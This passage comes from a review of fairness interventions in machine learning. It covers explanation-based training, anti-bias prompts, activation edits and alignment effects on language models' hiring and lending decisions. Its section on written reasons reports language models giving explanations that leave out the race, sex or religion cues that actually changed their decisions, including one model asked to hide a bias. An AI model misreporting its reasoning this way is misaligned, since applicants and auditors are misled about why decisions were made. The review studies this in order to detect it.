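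The example shows that near-perfect parity can coexist with large differences in explanation. But the researchers chose it as the worst case, and they do not report how accurate the network was in that trial. About 89% of the students in the data passed, and a network that predicted success for nearly everyone would achieve near-perfect parity for that reason alone.

Germino and colleagues argue that a law school using such a model would admit many more men than women with the same undergraduate grades. EDiff alone cannot establish this because it adds up absolute differences. A penalty for being male and a larger reward for a man's grades both increase the total, even if they cancel out and give a man and a woman with otherwise identical applications the same score.

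### Why a parity constraint can reverse a preference

*Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* gives the best explanation of why fixing outcomes can change how a model uses the protected attribute. The researchers applied a fairness penalty, the reductions method and adversarial debiasing to seven datasets, aiming for demographic parity. All three considerably narrowed the gap between groups in the rate of favourable decisions.

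On the datasets where GPF_FAE started close to zero, it stayed there, so similar people from different groups still had clearly different attributions. On COMPAS and the law school data, ordinary networks had passed the test, with values of 0.619 and 0.422, but failed it after the intervention. SHAP values for the protected attribute show that membership of the advantaged group raised people's scores or made little difference before the intervention, and lowered them afterwards.

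In a simpler experiment from the same study, the researchers isolated the mechanism by training a logistic regression on the group label and on features only weakly correlated with it, then setting the label's weight by hand to 100 different values. At a weight of zero, the model treated both groups alike and GPF_FAE was at or near 1, but a gap in favourable decisions remained because the groups differed in their other features. As the weight moved in favour of the disadvantaged group, GPF_FAE fell throughout, while the gap shrank and later grew again, so the gap was smallest at a nonzero weight.

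This fits the theorem on group-specific cut-offs. A model that has the group label can reach parity by adding a constant to one group's scores, which lowers GPF_FAE even if the model weighs income and tenure exactly as before. So the experiment is good evidence that parity constraints make a model treat group membership differently, but it doesn't show that they make the model weigh the other features differently for each group, which is the hidden bias that concerns Popoola and Sheppard.

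### Whether the two kinds of fairness are independent

Popoola and Sheppard call outcome fairness and procedural fairness "orthogonal". The example of the lender with swapped weights shows that a model can have one without the other, but the experiments suggest that the two are often linked in practice.

*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* reports measures of both reasoning and outcomes for models built to be procedurally fair or unfair on nine datasets. All nine unfair models also had a gap in favourable decisions of more than 0.10, the usual limit for calling a model fair. This is partly because the researchers had resampled four of the datasets to make them more biased. Seven of the nine procedurally fair models stayed under the limit. The exceptions were the models for COMPAS, with a gap of 0.182, and for a Dutch census dataset, with a gap of 0.140.

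A model's outcomes can also differ between groups when its reasoning shows no detectable difference. The ordinary COMPAS network, which had race among its inputs, had a gap of 0.239 in predicted reoffending between the two groups. Its attributions for similar people from the two groups were not detectably different, so an auditor who looked only at reasoning would have passed it.

The later study, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, assigned people at random to two fake groups unrelated to anything else in the data. It then trained networks to make the attributions of similar people from the two groups as different as possible. The resulting gaps in favourable decisions between the groups ranged from 0.206 to 0.466, so differences in reasoning created differences in outcomes where the data contained none. Swapping the weights on two interchangeable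 features would have made the attributions differ without creating these gaps, but training evidently produced the more obvious solution of favouring one group.

One result in the same study counts against the claim that every family fails. To obtain unbiased data, the researchers used a pre-processing method called learning fair representations, which replaces the original features with new ones that hide group membership. Networks trained on the new features passed the GPF_FAE test even when the researchers tried to train them to be unfair, because the new features lacked the information needed to tell the groups apart.

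As with the disparate impact remover, though, the attributions refer to the transformed features, so the metric can't detect whether the transformation itself treats the two groups differently.

Yang and Howe (2024), in *Does a Fair Model Produce Fair Explanations?*, measured each group's average attributions and found that these can differ even when a model's outcomes are fair. When they trained networks with a penalty for unfair outcomes, the difference in average attributions tended to shrink as well. They note that theory does not guarantee this, but they prove that, under moderate assumptions, controlling one kind of disparity can influence the other.

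The choice of measure partly explains why their result is more favourable. Attributions add up to the score, so the differences between two groups' average attributions, summed over all features, equal the difference between their average scores. A penalty that brings the average scores together pushes that sum towards zero. The differences for individual features often shrink too, but they don't have to. Income could contribute 0.05 more in one group and tenure 0.05 less, and the average scores would still match.

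Comparing averages can also miss the problem. For the lender with swapped weights, both groups have the same average income and tenure. If attributions start from the average applicant, each feature's contributions average zero in both groups, so the lender looks consistent.

### Changes without a comparison between groups

Some experiments measure how an intervention changes a model's reasoning but not whether the groups become more alike. Anderson and Visweswaran found that constrained training can reorder a model's most important features. Inácio and colleagues used simulated loan data to compare how features contribute, singly and in pairs, before and after adding a demographic parity constraint. The constrained models relied on more features and less on a few dominant ones.

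The constraint could not reduce the influence of highly predictive pairs of features without an unacceptable loss of performance, so some constrained models still relied heavily on a few pairs. Pairs with overlapping information mostly kept their influence, particularly in the most biased scenarios, and sometimes became more influential. A few contributions changed sign.

Inácio and colleagues illustrate these patterns with individual applicants chosen at random, and they warn that randomness in the constraint adds some variation. Their results still suggest that an intervention can change a model's reasoning without targeting it. A lender that adds such a constraint may need to give applicants different reasons for its decisions.

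The table sets out the evidence for each family of interventions. Only threshold adjustment has a result that holds for every model.

| Family | What it changes | Evidence on reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold adjustment | The cut-offs applied to a finished score | Proof that the score's attributions stay the same. Reported changes in CEC, GCIG and EDiff must have another cause. |
| Reweighing | How much each record counts in training, and so the retrained score | None of these experiments tested it. In theory, it can shift one group's scores or make proxies count for more. |
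| Data repair | The feature values, and so the retrained score | Slightly better EDiff rank than no intervention (5.12 against 6.05). Higher CEC on three of four datasets, but with signs of a faulty set-up. |
| Constrained training | The training objective, and so the retrained score | Feature rankings change, with correlations of 0.61 to 0.96 before and after. The reductions method improved outcomes but had a worse EDiff rank (6.96 against 6.05). Parity constraints reversed the effect of the group label. |
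| Adversarial debiasing | The training objective, and so the score and hidden representation | CEC within 0.007 of the unconstrained network on all four datasets. Lower GCIG on German Credit (0.152 against 0.190). Worst EDiff rank of nine methods (7.45), with little gain in outcomes. |

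## Training models on their own explanations

A developer can also make consistent reasoning an explicit goal of training. Several recent methods do this by adding a penalty for differences between explanations:

total loss = prediction loss + λ₁ × outcome penalty + λ₂ × explanation penalty

The outcome penalty is usually a standard one, such as a penalty for unequal error rates. The explanation penalty measures how far apart two sets of attributions are. It targets the model's reasoning directly because it depends on how much each feature contributes to the score. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each penalty.

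### One training step

Take the lender that weights income by 0.5 and tenure by 0.3 in group 0, and the other way round in group 1. Training picks an applicant from group 0 and a comparable one from group 1, both with income 0.4 and tenure 0.5. Measured from a baseline of zero, their attributions are (0.20, 0.15) and (0.12, 0.25). The squared distance between them is

(0.20 − 0.12)² + (0.15 − 0.25)² = 0.0164

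Training then works out how this distance responds to each weight. For group 0's weight on income, the slope is 2 × 0.08 × 0.4 = 0.064, so training lowers that weight. For group 1's weight on income the slope is −0.064, so training raises it. The slopes for the two weights on tenure are −0.10 and 0.10. With a step size of 1 and no other terms in the loss, the new weights are:

| | Income | Tenure |
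|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 0.436 | 0.40 |
| Group 1 | 0.364 | 0.40 |

One step closed the gap in the tenure weights and cut the gap in the income weights from 0.20 to 0.072. In real training, the prediction loss and the outcome penalty both change the same weights at once.

A neural network's attributions come from the slope of its score with respect to each feature, not from a separate list of weights stored for each group. Training therefore has to calculate how those slopes change with the network's parameters. Standard software can do this only if the attribution method is differentiable, and the calculation takes extra time.

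### What each method compares

FAIRX, the training method in *Procedural Fairness via Group Counterfactual Explanation*, uses GCIG as its penalty, so it compares one person's attributions from two baselines. Popoola and Sheppard's CEC training compares two matched people and penalises the square of the CEC score, so large differences count disproportionately.

Integrated gradients requires computing the slope at several points between the baseline and the person. FAIRX uses 8 or 16 points, which makes training roughly 8 or 16 times slower. CEC training uses 32, but Popoola and Sheppard estimate that parallel computation limits the slowdown to three to five times. Only training is slower, and the finished network makes decisions as fast as any other.

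In *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning*, computing the GPF_FAE metric for a logistic regression took 85 seconds on average with SHAP and 0.25 seconds with integrated gradients. Because SHAP is slow and GPF_FAE provides no gradient for training, *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* trains on a substitute, the difference between matched people's raw slopes.

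Germino and colleagues reduce the computation SHAP requires by training two networks together. In each round, the explainer, FastSHAP, first updates its estimates of the main network's SHAP values. The main network then updates to reduce the sum of an F1 loss, the gap in approval rates and EDiff. On the Adult data, this took 19 times as long as training for F1 alone, including the search for good settings. Computing the explanation terms on a small sample of records, which grew during training, cut this to about three times as long.

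The published algorithm doesn't make clear how the main network can reduce EDiff. The explainer is a separate network, so something must link its output to the main network's parameters. FastSHAP normally adjusts its attributions so that they add up to the main network's score. If this adjustment is the only link, the penalty influences the main network only through the difference between a person's two scores, not through how each score is divided among features.

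Two other methods take the quality of explanations into account. *Fairness and Explainability* (2022) trained networks to give both groups explanations of similar quality and found that this also helped make outcomes fairer. FEU, which Popoola and Sheppard built around their stability metric GESD, uses a genetic algorithm instead of gradients through attributions. The algorithm tries different learning rates, training lengths and decision thresholds, and keeps the networks with the best trade-offs. These settings give little control over how the score uses the features, and the threshold gives none. On German Credit and two sets of student records, a reweighed logistic regression had a GESD no higher than FEU's.

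### Results of FAIRX and CEC training

Both methods lowered their own metric on every dataset. The table compares each with an unconstrained network from the same study.

| Method and dataset | Explanation metric | Equalized-odds gap | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAIRX, German Credit | 0.190 → 0.066 | 0.333 → 0.120 | 0.830 → 0.833 |
| FAIRX, COMPAS | 0.193 → 0.034 | 0.023 → 0.023 | 0.967 → 0.967 |
| FAIRX, Adult | 0.191 → 0.054 | 0.142 → 0.141 | 0.669 → 0.676 |
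| FAIRX, Bank Marketing | 0.169 → 0.057 | 0.076 → 0.062 | 0.538 → 0.534 |
| CEC, German Credit | 0.559 → 0.208 | 0.210 → 0.018 | 0.826 → 0.815 |
| CEC, Adult | 0.478 → 0.083 | 0.124 → 0.062 | 0.678 → 0.656 |
| CEC, mortgages | 0.360 → 0.159 | 0.006 → 0.008 | 0.989 → 0.968 |
| CEC, invented data | 0.293 → 0.275 | 0.049 → 0.019 | 0.937 → 0.951 |

These reductions are far larger than any the standard interventions achieved on the same metrics. The narrower outcome gaps are harder to attribute to the explanation penalty, because both methods also include an outcome penalty.

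A lower GCIG does not necessarily mean more consistent treatment. In the earlier example of a lender with one formula for everyone, a repayer's two sets of attributions were 1.71 apart because one group earned more. Cutting the weight on income from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces this gap to 0.63, although the lender treated the groups identically before and after the change.

A network can take a similar shortcut to a lower CEC score by relying on fewer features. If it used only one feature, every person's scaled attribution would be 1 or −1, and any matched pair on the same side of the baseline would get a perfect score of zero. Popoola and Sheppard leave a feature-by-feature breakdown of the score to future work, so it is unclear how much of the fall on Adult happened this way.

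FAIRX's ablation, which adds the penalties one at a time on COMPAS, does little to confirm the main result. The explanation penalty alone lowered GCIG from 0.030 to 0.028, and both penalties together lowered it to 0.023. But the network without penalties already scored lower (0.030) than FAIRX did in the main comparison (0.034), so the two experiments may have measured GCIG on different scales.

### A network that may approve everyone

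Popoola and Sheppard's ablation on German Credit seems to give a much stronger result:

| Training loss | F1 | Equalized-odds gap | CEC | Hidden bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 0.8205 | 0.2615 | 0.578 | 70.5% |
| With outcome penalty | 0.8401 | 0.3460 | 0.570 | 71.4% |
| With explanation penalty | 0.8235 | 0.0000 | 0.233 | 21.0% |
| With both | 0.8352 | 0.0696 | 0.236 | 23.3% |

Unlike the outcome penalty, the explanation penalty alone cut the share of people with hidden bias, to 21%. It also reduced the equalized-odds gap to exactly zero, although that loss had no term for equal error rates. Popoola and Sheppard suggest that consistent reasoning may be the more fundamental goal, and that fair outcomes follow from it.

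There is a simpler explanation for the zero. In German Credit, 70% of borrowers are good risks. A network that approves everyone finds all of them, and 70% of its approvals are correct, so

F1 = (2 × 0.7 × 1) / (0.7 + 1) = 1.4 / 1.7 = 0.8235

This matches the reported F1 to four decimal places. Approving everyone also gives both groups true-positive and false-positive rates of 100%, so the gap between the groups is exactly zero. The network therefore probably approved every applicant in the test data, though this is an inference from two numbers. The share of applicants approved would confirm it or rule it out.

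The network's output score can't have been constant, because its attributions, and therefore its CEC score, would have been zero. More likely, the output score varied but never fell below the cut-off. Popoola and Sheppard report that explanation penalties with weights of 2 and above pushed the network towards near-constant predictions, but their default weight is 1.

If the inference is right, the zero gap is not evidence that consistent reasoning leads to fair outcomes. The inference casts less doubt on the fall in hidden bias, because the network trained with both penalties reached 23% without approving everyone. However, its F1 of 0.8352 was only slightly better than that of a rule that approves everyone.

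CEC training's German Credit results in the main comparison raise the same concern. Its F1 of 0.815 is lower than approving everyone would achieve, and the two groups' approval rates differed by less than one percentage point. The model's scores still ranked borrowers better than chance, so a bank could get more informative decisions by moving the cut-off. On Adult, where about a quarter of people are high earners, predicting a high income for everyone would give an F1 of only about 0.4, so a constant prediction cannot explain CEC training's 0.656.

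Germino and colleagues anticipated that a classifier could look fair by predicting the same value for everyone, and they included F1 in their loss to prevent this. This works when positive outcomes are rare, but on their law school data, where 89% of students pass, predicting success for everyone would give an F1 of 0.94.

Germino and colleagues also trained a network only on EDiff, with no term for accuracy. Among nine methods, it had the best average rank on EDiff (2.49) and the worst on F1 (7.86). This is a more extreme test than Popoola and Sheppard's, whose loss always included a prediction term. When Germino and colleagues combined EDiff with the F1 loss, the network predicted much better but improved less on EDiff.

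Among the eight versions of the loss, the one that optimized only for equal approval rates ranked second on EDiff, but its predictions were again useless. Its training did not target explanations, but a network whose output hardly varies has a small EDiff anyway.

### Removing or weakening particular features

*Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* starts from a trained model that treats groups inconsistently and looks for the features responsible. It runs the GPF_FAE test on each feature's attributions separately and flags features with a p-value of 0.05 or less. On the Adult data, the test flagged sex and relationship status in every run. Relationship status is an obvious proxy for sex because its values include "husband" and "wife". Other features, such as weekly hours, were flagged only in some runs. A threshold of 0.05 will flag about one harmless feature in 20 by chance, which may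 account for some of this variation.

The simpler remedy is to delete the flagged features and retrain. Across nine datasets, average accuracy fell from 83.3% to 82.5%, and GPF_FAE came close to its best value of 1 on six of them. The gaps in outcomes also narrowed considerably.

The alternative keeps the existing model and continues training with a penalty on the flagged features:

new loss = prediction loss + α × Σₖ average | ∂(prediction loss) / ∂xₖ |

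Each term in the sum measures how strongly a small change in one flagged feature would affect the loss. Accuracy fell further, to 81.5%, but the modified model should stay closer to the original. Plots of the decision boundaries on one dataset supported this. Small values of α left the features' influence intact, and large ones ruined the predictions.

These were favourable cases because the researchers had chosen or built the models to be unfair, sometimes by resampling the data or rewarding disparity during training. Much of the unfairness came from the protected attribute and its proxies, which a lender can often drop with little downside.

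Deletion works less well if a legitimate feature counts differently in each group. For the lender with swapped weights, the attributions for income and tenure both have different spreads in the two groups, so with enough data the test would flag both features. Deleting them would leave the lender with no useful information, whereas deleting only the group label would have forced it to use one formula for everyone.

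The penalty method builds on work by Dimanov and colleagues (2020), who used a similar penalty to show how a model can conceal unfairness. They reduced the attribution of the protected attribute almost to zero, yet the model's outcomes remained unfair. The later method also penalises proxies, which should make concealment harder, but it covers only the proxies that the test finds.

### Testing with a measure that training did not use

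Any penalty tends to improve the metric it is based on, so a better score on that metric is weak evidence that the model has changed in the intended way. Some published comparisons favor the penalized method for this reason. Popoola and Sheppard report that in all 20 runs, no competing method beat CEC training on F1, outcome gap and CEC score at once. But a method with the lowest CEC score in a run can't be beaten on all three, however badly it does on the other two. Popoola and Sheppard acknowledge this structural advantage.

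Attributions can also improve without any effect on applicants. If a network used monthly income for one group and annual income for the other, the penalty could push it to use monthly income for both without changing any applicant's score.

One way to check is to use a different metric. In Germino and colleagues' comparison of nine methods, the network trained only on EDiff had an excellent EDiff but ranked near the bottom on GPF_FAE (6.53). The network trained on all three terms had the best average rank on GPF_FAE, at 4.02 compared with 4.72 for a network trained only for F1. This improvement is modest but more convincing than the much larger one on EDiff. Germino and colleagues also measured EDiff with a new explainer fitted to the finished network, so the network cannot merely have learned to exploit the explainer used in training.

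Another option is to change the attribution method. *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning* does this in part, training on raw slopes but evaluating with a metric based on SHAP. It reports that training improved procedural fairness on one artificial and six real datasets, and also improved outcomes when the data were biased. FAIRX and CEC training use integrated gradients for both training and evaluation, and both papers leave other attribution methods to future work.

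The most direct check is to raise the income of two matched applicants from different groups by 0.1 and compare how much their scores change, which requires no attributions. With the swapped weights, one score rises by 0.05 and the other by 0.03. The changes to the inputs have to be realistic, so an auditor who raises monthly income must also raise annual income.

In their survey, Popoola and Sheppard argue that no explanation method applied to a finished model can certify that it reasons fairly, because fair reasoning is about what would happen if a person's group were different. That can't be determined from data without causal assumptions. Changing the model's inputs reduces this problem for features such as income, where the auditor chooses the change, but does not solve it for race or sex.

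### Evidence from hate-speech detection

The most thorough test of whether explanation-based training changes behaviour is *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), a study of models that label online comments as toxic or not. In text, an auditor can change the group by replacing the words that name it, for example "Muslim" with "Christian". The researchers called the resulting change in the model's predicted probability individual unfairness, and compared it with the attributions of those words under 16 variants of attribution methods.

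Within a single model, the better attribution methods identified biased predictions well. For Qwen3-4B, a small language model, the researchers ranked 4,000 predictions by how strongly the words naming a racial group influenced them. Replacing those words changed the predicted probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the top half and 0.09 in the bottom half.

Attributions were much less useful for choosing the fairest of several models. No attribution method consistently matched the simpler method of replacing the words in a sample of comments and measuring the change. The researchers suggest that methods for reducing bias also alter a model's attributions, so the attributions are no longer comparable between models. A bank that picked the model with the best-looking explanations could likewise fail to pick the fairest one.

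Wang and colleagues trained models with an added penalty on the attributions of words that name a group. This consistently narrowed the gaps between groups in false-negative rates, the share of toxic comments that a model misses. It also reduced individual unfairness for race, usually with little loss of accuracy. Both measures depend on the model's predictions, so the penalty changed the models' behavior as well as their explanations. The researchers chose the penalty's strength based on fairness on separate validation data, and they think this is why their results are better than those of Dimanov and colleagues, who tuned for accuracy.

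A model can also learn directly from edited inputs, without attributions. Training BERT on extra comments with the group words swapped reduced its individual unfairness for race from 3.17 to 0.50 points, but the gap in false-negative rates rose from 10.0 to 18.5 points.

The hate-speech penalty has a narrower aim than FAIRX or CEC training. It discourages a model from relying on words that name a group, but it does not compare how the model weighs the rest of a comment for different groups. A model could ignore the word "Muslim" and still treat an insult as more serious in comments about one religion if other words reveal the subject.

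Wang and colleagues also tested whether attributions could still reveal bias after training had suppressed them. They applied each method to BERT models trained to reduce racial bias. Occlusion, which deletes a word and records how the score changes, still worked well, as did several methods based on the size of the gradients. Attention-based explanations became much less reliable, especially if training had used them. Integrated gradients also got worse at detecting bias when the training penalty was based on gradients. FAIRX and CEC training rely on that combination, so their improvements need confirming with a method such as occlusion.

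## Language models: instructions, fine-tuning and edits to internal activity

A bank or an employer can also paste an applicant's file into a language model and ask for a yes or no. The model's probability of answering "yes" instead of "no" serves as the score. Income and tenure no longer have fixed places in the input, and a first name, a pronoun or a college can reveal the applicant's group.

Developers mostly either add an instruction not to discriminate to the prompt (the text the model receives) or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on chosen examples. Alignment is a broad form of fine-tuning that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful or prejudiced answers. The wording of an instruction to ignore race targets the model's reasoning, because it specifies a factor that should not count, but experiments are needed to show whether the model complies.

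### Instructions not to discriminate

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested four anti-bias instructions on 111 real information technology résumés, changing the candidate's name to signal race and sex. They averaged the results across the instructions, which ranged from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed framework for fair hiring. With a simple prompt, the gap in interview rates between Black and White candidates was about two percentage points or less.

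They then added an employer's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. Three commercial models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o) developed gaps of 6 to 9 points. Whenever a bias appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Deleting the phrases about diversity from the company description made little difference. Asking the commercial models to reason in writing first removed the gap, but it came back when they were also told to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

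An instruction can also narrow the gap between groups without making the model ignore the group. For *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) wrote 65 scenarios, such as a decision on a loan or a promotion. They gave two models eight versions of each scenario, with different combinations of race and sex, plus a blinded version that mentioned neither. The table shows the average distance between the models' answers and their own blinded answers, in log-odds of "yes" against "no".

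| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and sex | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know them | 9.24 | 5.46 |

The instructions reduced most of the differences between groups, although both models still favoured Black people. But every instruction moved the answers further from those given when the person's group was hidden, so the instructions changed the models' reasoning without making it group-blind. Some of the shifts don't matter in practice, since log-odds of 5 and 9 both mean a near-certain yes. Still, both models were more likely to answer yes when told to ignore race and sex, and that instruction should not have this effect.

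Christian and Mazor had more success when they let the models send a redacted question to a fresh copy of themselves. The models mostly accepted the copy's answer. But GPT-4.1 consulted a copy in only 24% of cases when told to ignore race and sex, and almost never when told not to discriminate. Under the "ignore" instruction, a third of its redacted questions still contained gendered pronouns. An employer could redact the questions itself, but proxies for race and sex could remain.

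### Neutralising a direction inside the model

Karvonen and Marks also tested an edit to the model's hidden representation, whose numbers are called activations. The edit leaves the model's parameters alone and works as follows at each layer:

1. Run the model on invented scenarios about people from two groups, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₁ and r₂.
2. Subtract r₂ from r₁, divide each entry by its usual variation, and scale the result to length 1. This gives u, a direction that separates the groups.
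3. Find the midpoint between the two averages along that direction: b = ½ × (r₁ · u + r₂ · u).
4. When the model reads a real résumé, move every activation v to the midpoint:

new v = v − (v · u − b) × u

Karvonen and Marks did this for race and for sex, at every layer and position in the text, then compared interview rates again.

Suppose a layer computes only two numbers and the direction u is (0.6, 0.8). The group averages along u are 3 and 1, so b = 2. A résumé with a White name produces (1, 3), and the same résumé with a Black name produces (−0.2, 1.4). The edit moves both to (0.4, 2.2). Later layers receive identical numbers, so they can't weigh the two candidates' experience differently. In a real network, some information about the group may remain in other directions or in nonlinear form, as it can after linear concept erasure.

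With the edit, the gaps fell below 2.5 points in every setting and usually below 1. The directions came from invented scenarios but worked on real résumés. They even worked when the only hint of race was an alumni group at a historically Black college. The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and 3.7 points for Gemma-3 12B. When the component along u was set to zero instead of to the midpoint, the Gemma-3 models could no longer give valid answers.

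The edit is meant to change the model's reasoning, and it does. It is less certain that the edit makes the reasoning more alike across groups, because Karvonen and Marks compared interview rates and did not compare, for example, how much an extra year of experience helped each group.

Similar edits have had more mixed results in other studies. Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave models conversations containing hints about the user, such as a mention of Kwanzaa, then asked for five films. Hints that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations of all five models, while hints that the user was White didn't change any model's recommendations. Removing the direction associated with a hint worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping.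 But the removal left other attributes' influence undisturbed only for some models and attributes. *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* (2025) reports that removing race-related features reduced racial bias for technical jobs but could increase it for manual ones.

### A race signal behind equal approvals

Researchers can also strengthen a group's direction to test whether it can sway decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications to Gemma-3 12B. The applications in each pair differed only in whether the name was typically Black or White. The model approved 27.13% of the applications with Black names and 27.27% of those with White names. Yet the average difference in activations between the two versions grew from almost nothing in the first layer to a length of about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then shrank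 to about 8 in the last.

The researchers then took 32 approved applications with White names and added the average difference, multiplied by up to 40, to the model's middle layers. At the highest setting, nearly all the approvals became refusals. Pushing applications with Black names in the opposite direction had little effect. In Qwen2.5-14B, applications with Black names were more sensitive than those with White names, and in Llama-3.1-8B the method did not reliably reverse decisions.

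Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that fair outputs can hide biases that affect decisions. Their experiment shows that the model can respond to the signal, but not that it does so when processing an ordinary application. The natural difference is about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 creates a disturbance far larger than any name would.

The unaltered decisions are better evidence about the model's reasoning, and they are reassuring. If the model weighed credit scores differently by race, it would often reach different decisions on applications that differ only in the applicant's name. It did so for only 22 of the 1,500 pairs, favouring the White name in 12 and the Black name in 10. This test is stricter than comparing approval rates, because the lender with swapped weights would pass a comparison of rates. But it covers only a bare prompt, and Karvonen and Marks found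 that Gemma-3 12B became biased in hiring once the prompt included realistic details. A model may use the hidden signal in such cases, but neither study tested this.

### What fine-tuning changes

Like adversarial debiasing, fine-tuning can make a language model's answers fairer without removing information about the group. In *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters*, Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov (2022) trained RoBERTa, a small language model, to predict people's occupations from their biographies. The model's true-positive rates favoured women more in occupations with more women, with a correlation of 0.76. Dropping biographies until each occupation had as many women as men reduced the correlation to 0.32, but a probe could still extract gender about as easily as before. When Orgad and colleagues then retrained only the model's last layer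 on the original data, the correlation rose to 0.70.

Deleting names and gendered words from the training data had the opposite result. It made gender much harder to extract but lowered the correlation only to 0.70. The study is mainly evidence about whether an intervention changes the inside of a model, which depended on the method.

Larger models that pass standard bias tests can still associate groups with stereotypes. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, tested eight models in 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus. GPT-4 correctly identified 98% of the questions that gave too little information to single out a person. But when asked to label a list of words "black" or "white", it labeled all eight pleasant words "white" and all eight unpleasant words "black". In another test, it wrote profiles of a Black and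 a White candidate, then recommended one for an executive job and the other for a secretarial job. It recommended the White candidate for the executive job more often.

Across the eight models, Bai and colleagues found biased associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes and biased decisions for 19 as well, though the decisions were less skewed. This supports the claim that a model can give acceptable answers and still treat groups differently. The study did not compare the models with their unaligned versions, so it can't show whether alignment changed the associations. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* found similar associations on medical topics, with an average score of 0.45 for ChatGPT-4o, where 0 means no bias.

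Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Aligned but Blind*, compared Llama 3 70B with and without alignment. Alignment reduced the share of biased answers to direct questions about racial stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%. But on word associations, where 50% would be unbiased, it raised the share of answers linking "black" to negative words, guilt or weapons from 64.1% to 91.4%.

To find out why, Sun and colleagues copied activations for "black" and "white" from the word test into a question about whether a hidden word referred to race or color. The answers favoured "color" when the activations came from an aligned model, but favoured neither option by much when they came from the unaligned version. Sun and colleagues suggest that the aligned model doesn't represent the words as racial, so its training against racism has no effect. Fine-tuning a model to treat the words as racial lowered the share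 of biased answers on word associations from 97.3% to 42.4%.

This is evidence that alignment changes a model's internal representation of race. The explanation is less certain because the internal tests used the 8B version of Llama 3, which still gave biased answers to 61.1% of the direct questions after alignment, so it was not the apparently unbiased model that the explanation is meant to cover. The relevance to hiring is also limited, because résumés normally include names, and the biased share was only 38.5% when the word test used typically Black and White names. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that reasoning before answering can reduce such biases.

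Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) provide the most direct evidence on how models weigh qualifications, in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*. They gave 29 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70,800 pairs of invented candidates to choose between for jobs in 177 occupations. Each résumé stated the candidate's sex, race and disability status, and the researchers used a regression to estimate how much each characteristic affected the choice. Aligned models chose women 13% more often than otherwise identical men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than those without disabilities.

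In ten pairs of aligned and unaligned models, alignment multiplied the weights on sex and race by about five and the penalty for disability by 2.5. However, the unaligned models hardly responded to anything in the résumés, and alignment also multiplied the weights on qualifications by roughly 3.4 to 4.5. Sex and race therefore gained some influence relative to qualifications, while disability lost some.

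The same qualifications also counted differently by group. General skills helped women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more than they helped others. Alignment more than tripled this difference for women and Black candidates and more than doubled it for disabled candidates. It also introduced an extra penalty for all three groups when a résumé listed no work experience. So alignment changed the models' reasoning and, in absolute terms, made it differ more across groups. The comparison covers alignment as a whole, so it doesn't show that training against prejudice was responsible. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) found a smaller effect in a different test, where fine-tuning generally raised the expertise scores of models' answers but left the order of demographic groups largely unchanged.

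### Written reasons

Unlike a credit-scoring formula, a language model can explain its decisions in words, but those explanations seldom reveal bias. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or sex in the reasons three commercial models gave in settings where their decisions were biased. They also tested Claude 4 Sonnet with its reasoning mode on, in a setting where it selected Black and female candidates for interviews more often, by 10 to 11 percentage points. Changing the demographic signal reversed its decision on 63 résumés, with no acknowledgment of this in any of the explanations.

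In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions. Another language model suggested attributes that might affect the decisions and rewrote each application to strengthen or remove them. An attribute counted as an unstated bias if it significantly shifted decisions but appeared as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Sex and race met this definition in most models, shifting decisions by 1.5 to 6 percentage points in favour of women and minorities.

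In one example, Claude Sonnet 4 refused a loan application and approved another that differed only in a sentence about religion. It cited the same debt-to-income ratio both times, as a decisive problem in the refusal and as outweighed by good credit in the approval. The refused applicant would conclude that the debt was the obstacle.

Grok 4.1 Fast was more open, citing one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its explanations, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. Sometimes it counted diversity in an applicant's favour, and sometimes it called the attribute irrelevant. This openness is not evidence of fairness, because the method discards any attribute that a model cites often, even one that also biases the decisions.

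Comparing a model's decisions on paired applications is a more reliable way to detect bias than reading its stated reasons. When Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply a bias without mentioning it in its explanations, their method still detected the bias in 85% of cases.

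## Whether each group should be judged by the same reasoning: law and ethics

An auditor may find that a model weighs income and tenure differently for two groups while approving both at the same rate. The usual objection is that similar cases should be judged by the same criteria. Popoola and Sheppard trace this principle to the psychologist Gerald Leventhal, who in 1980 named consistency as a core component of procedural justice. On this view, a decision-maker should apply the same rules to everyone and keep applying them over time.

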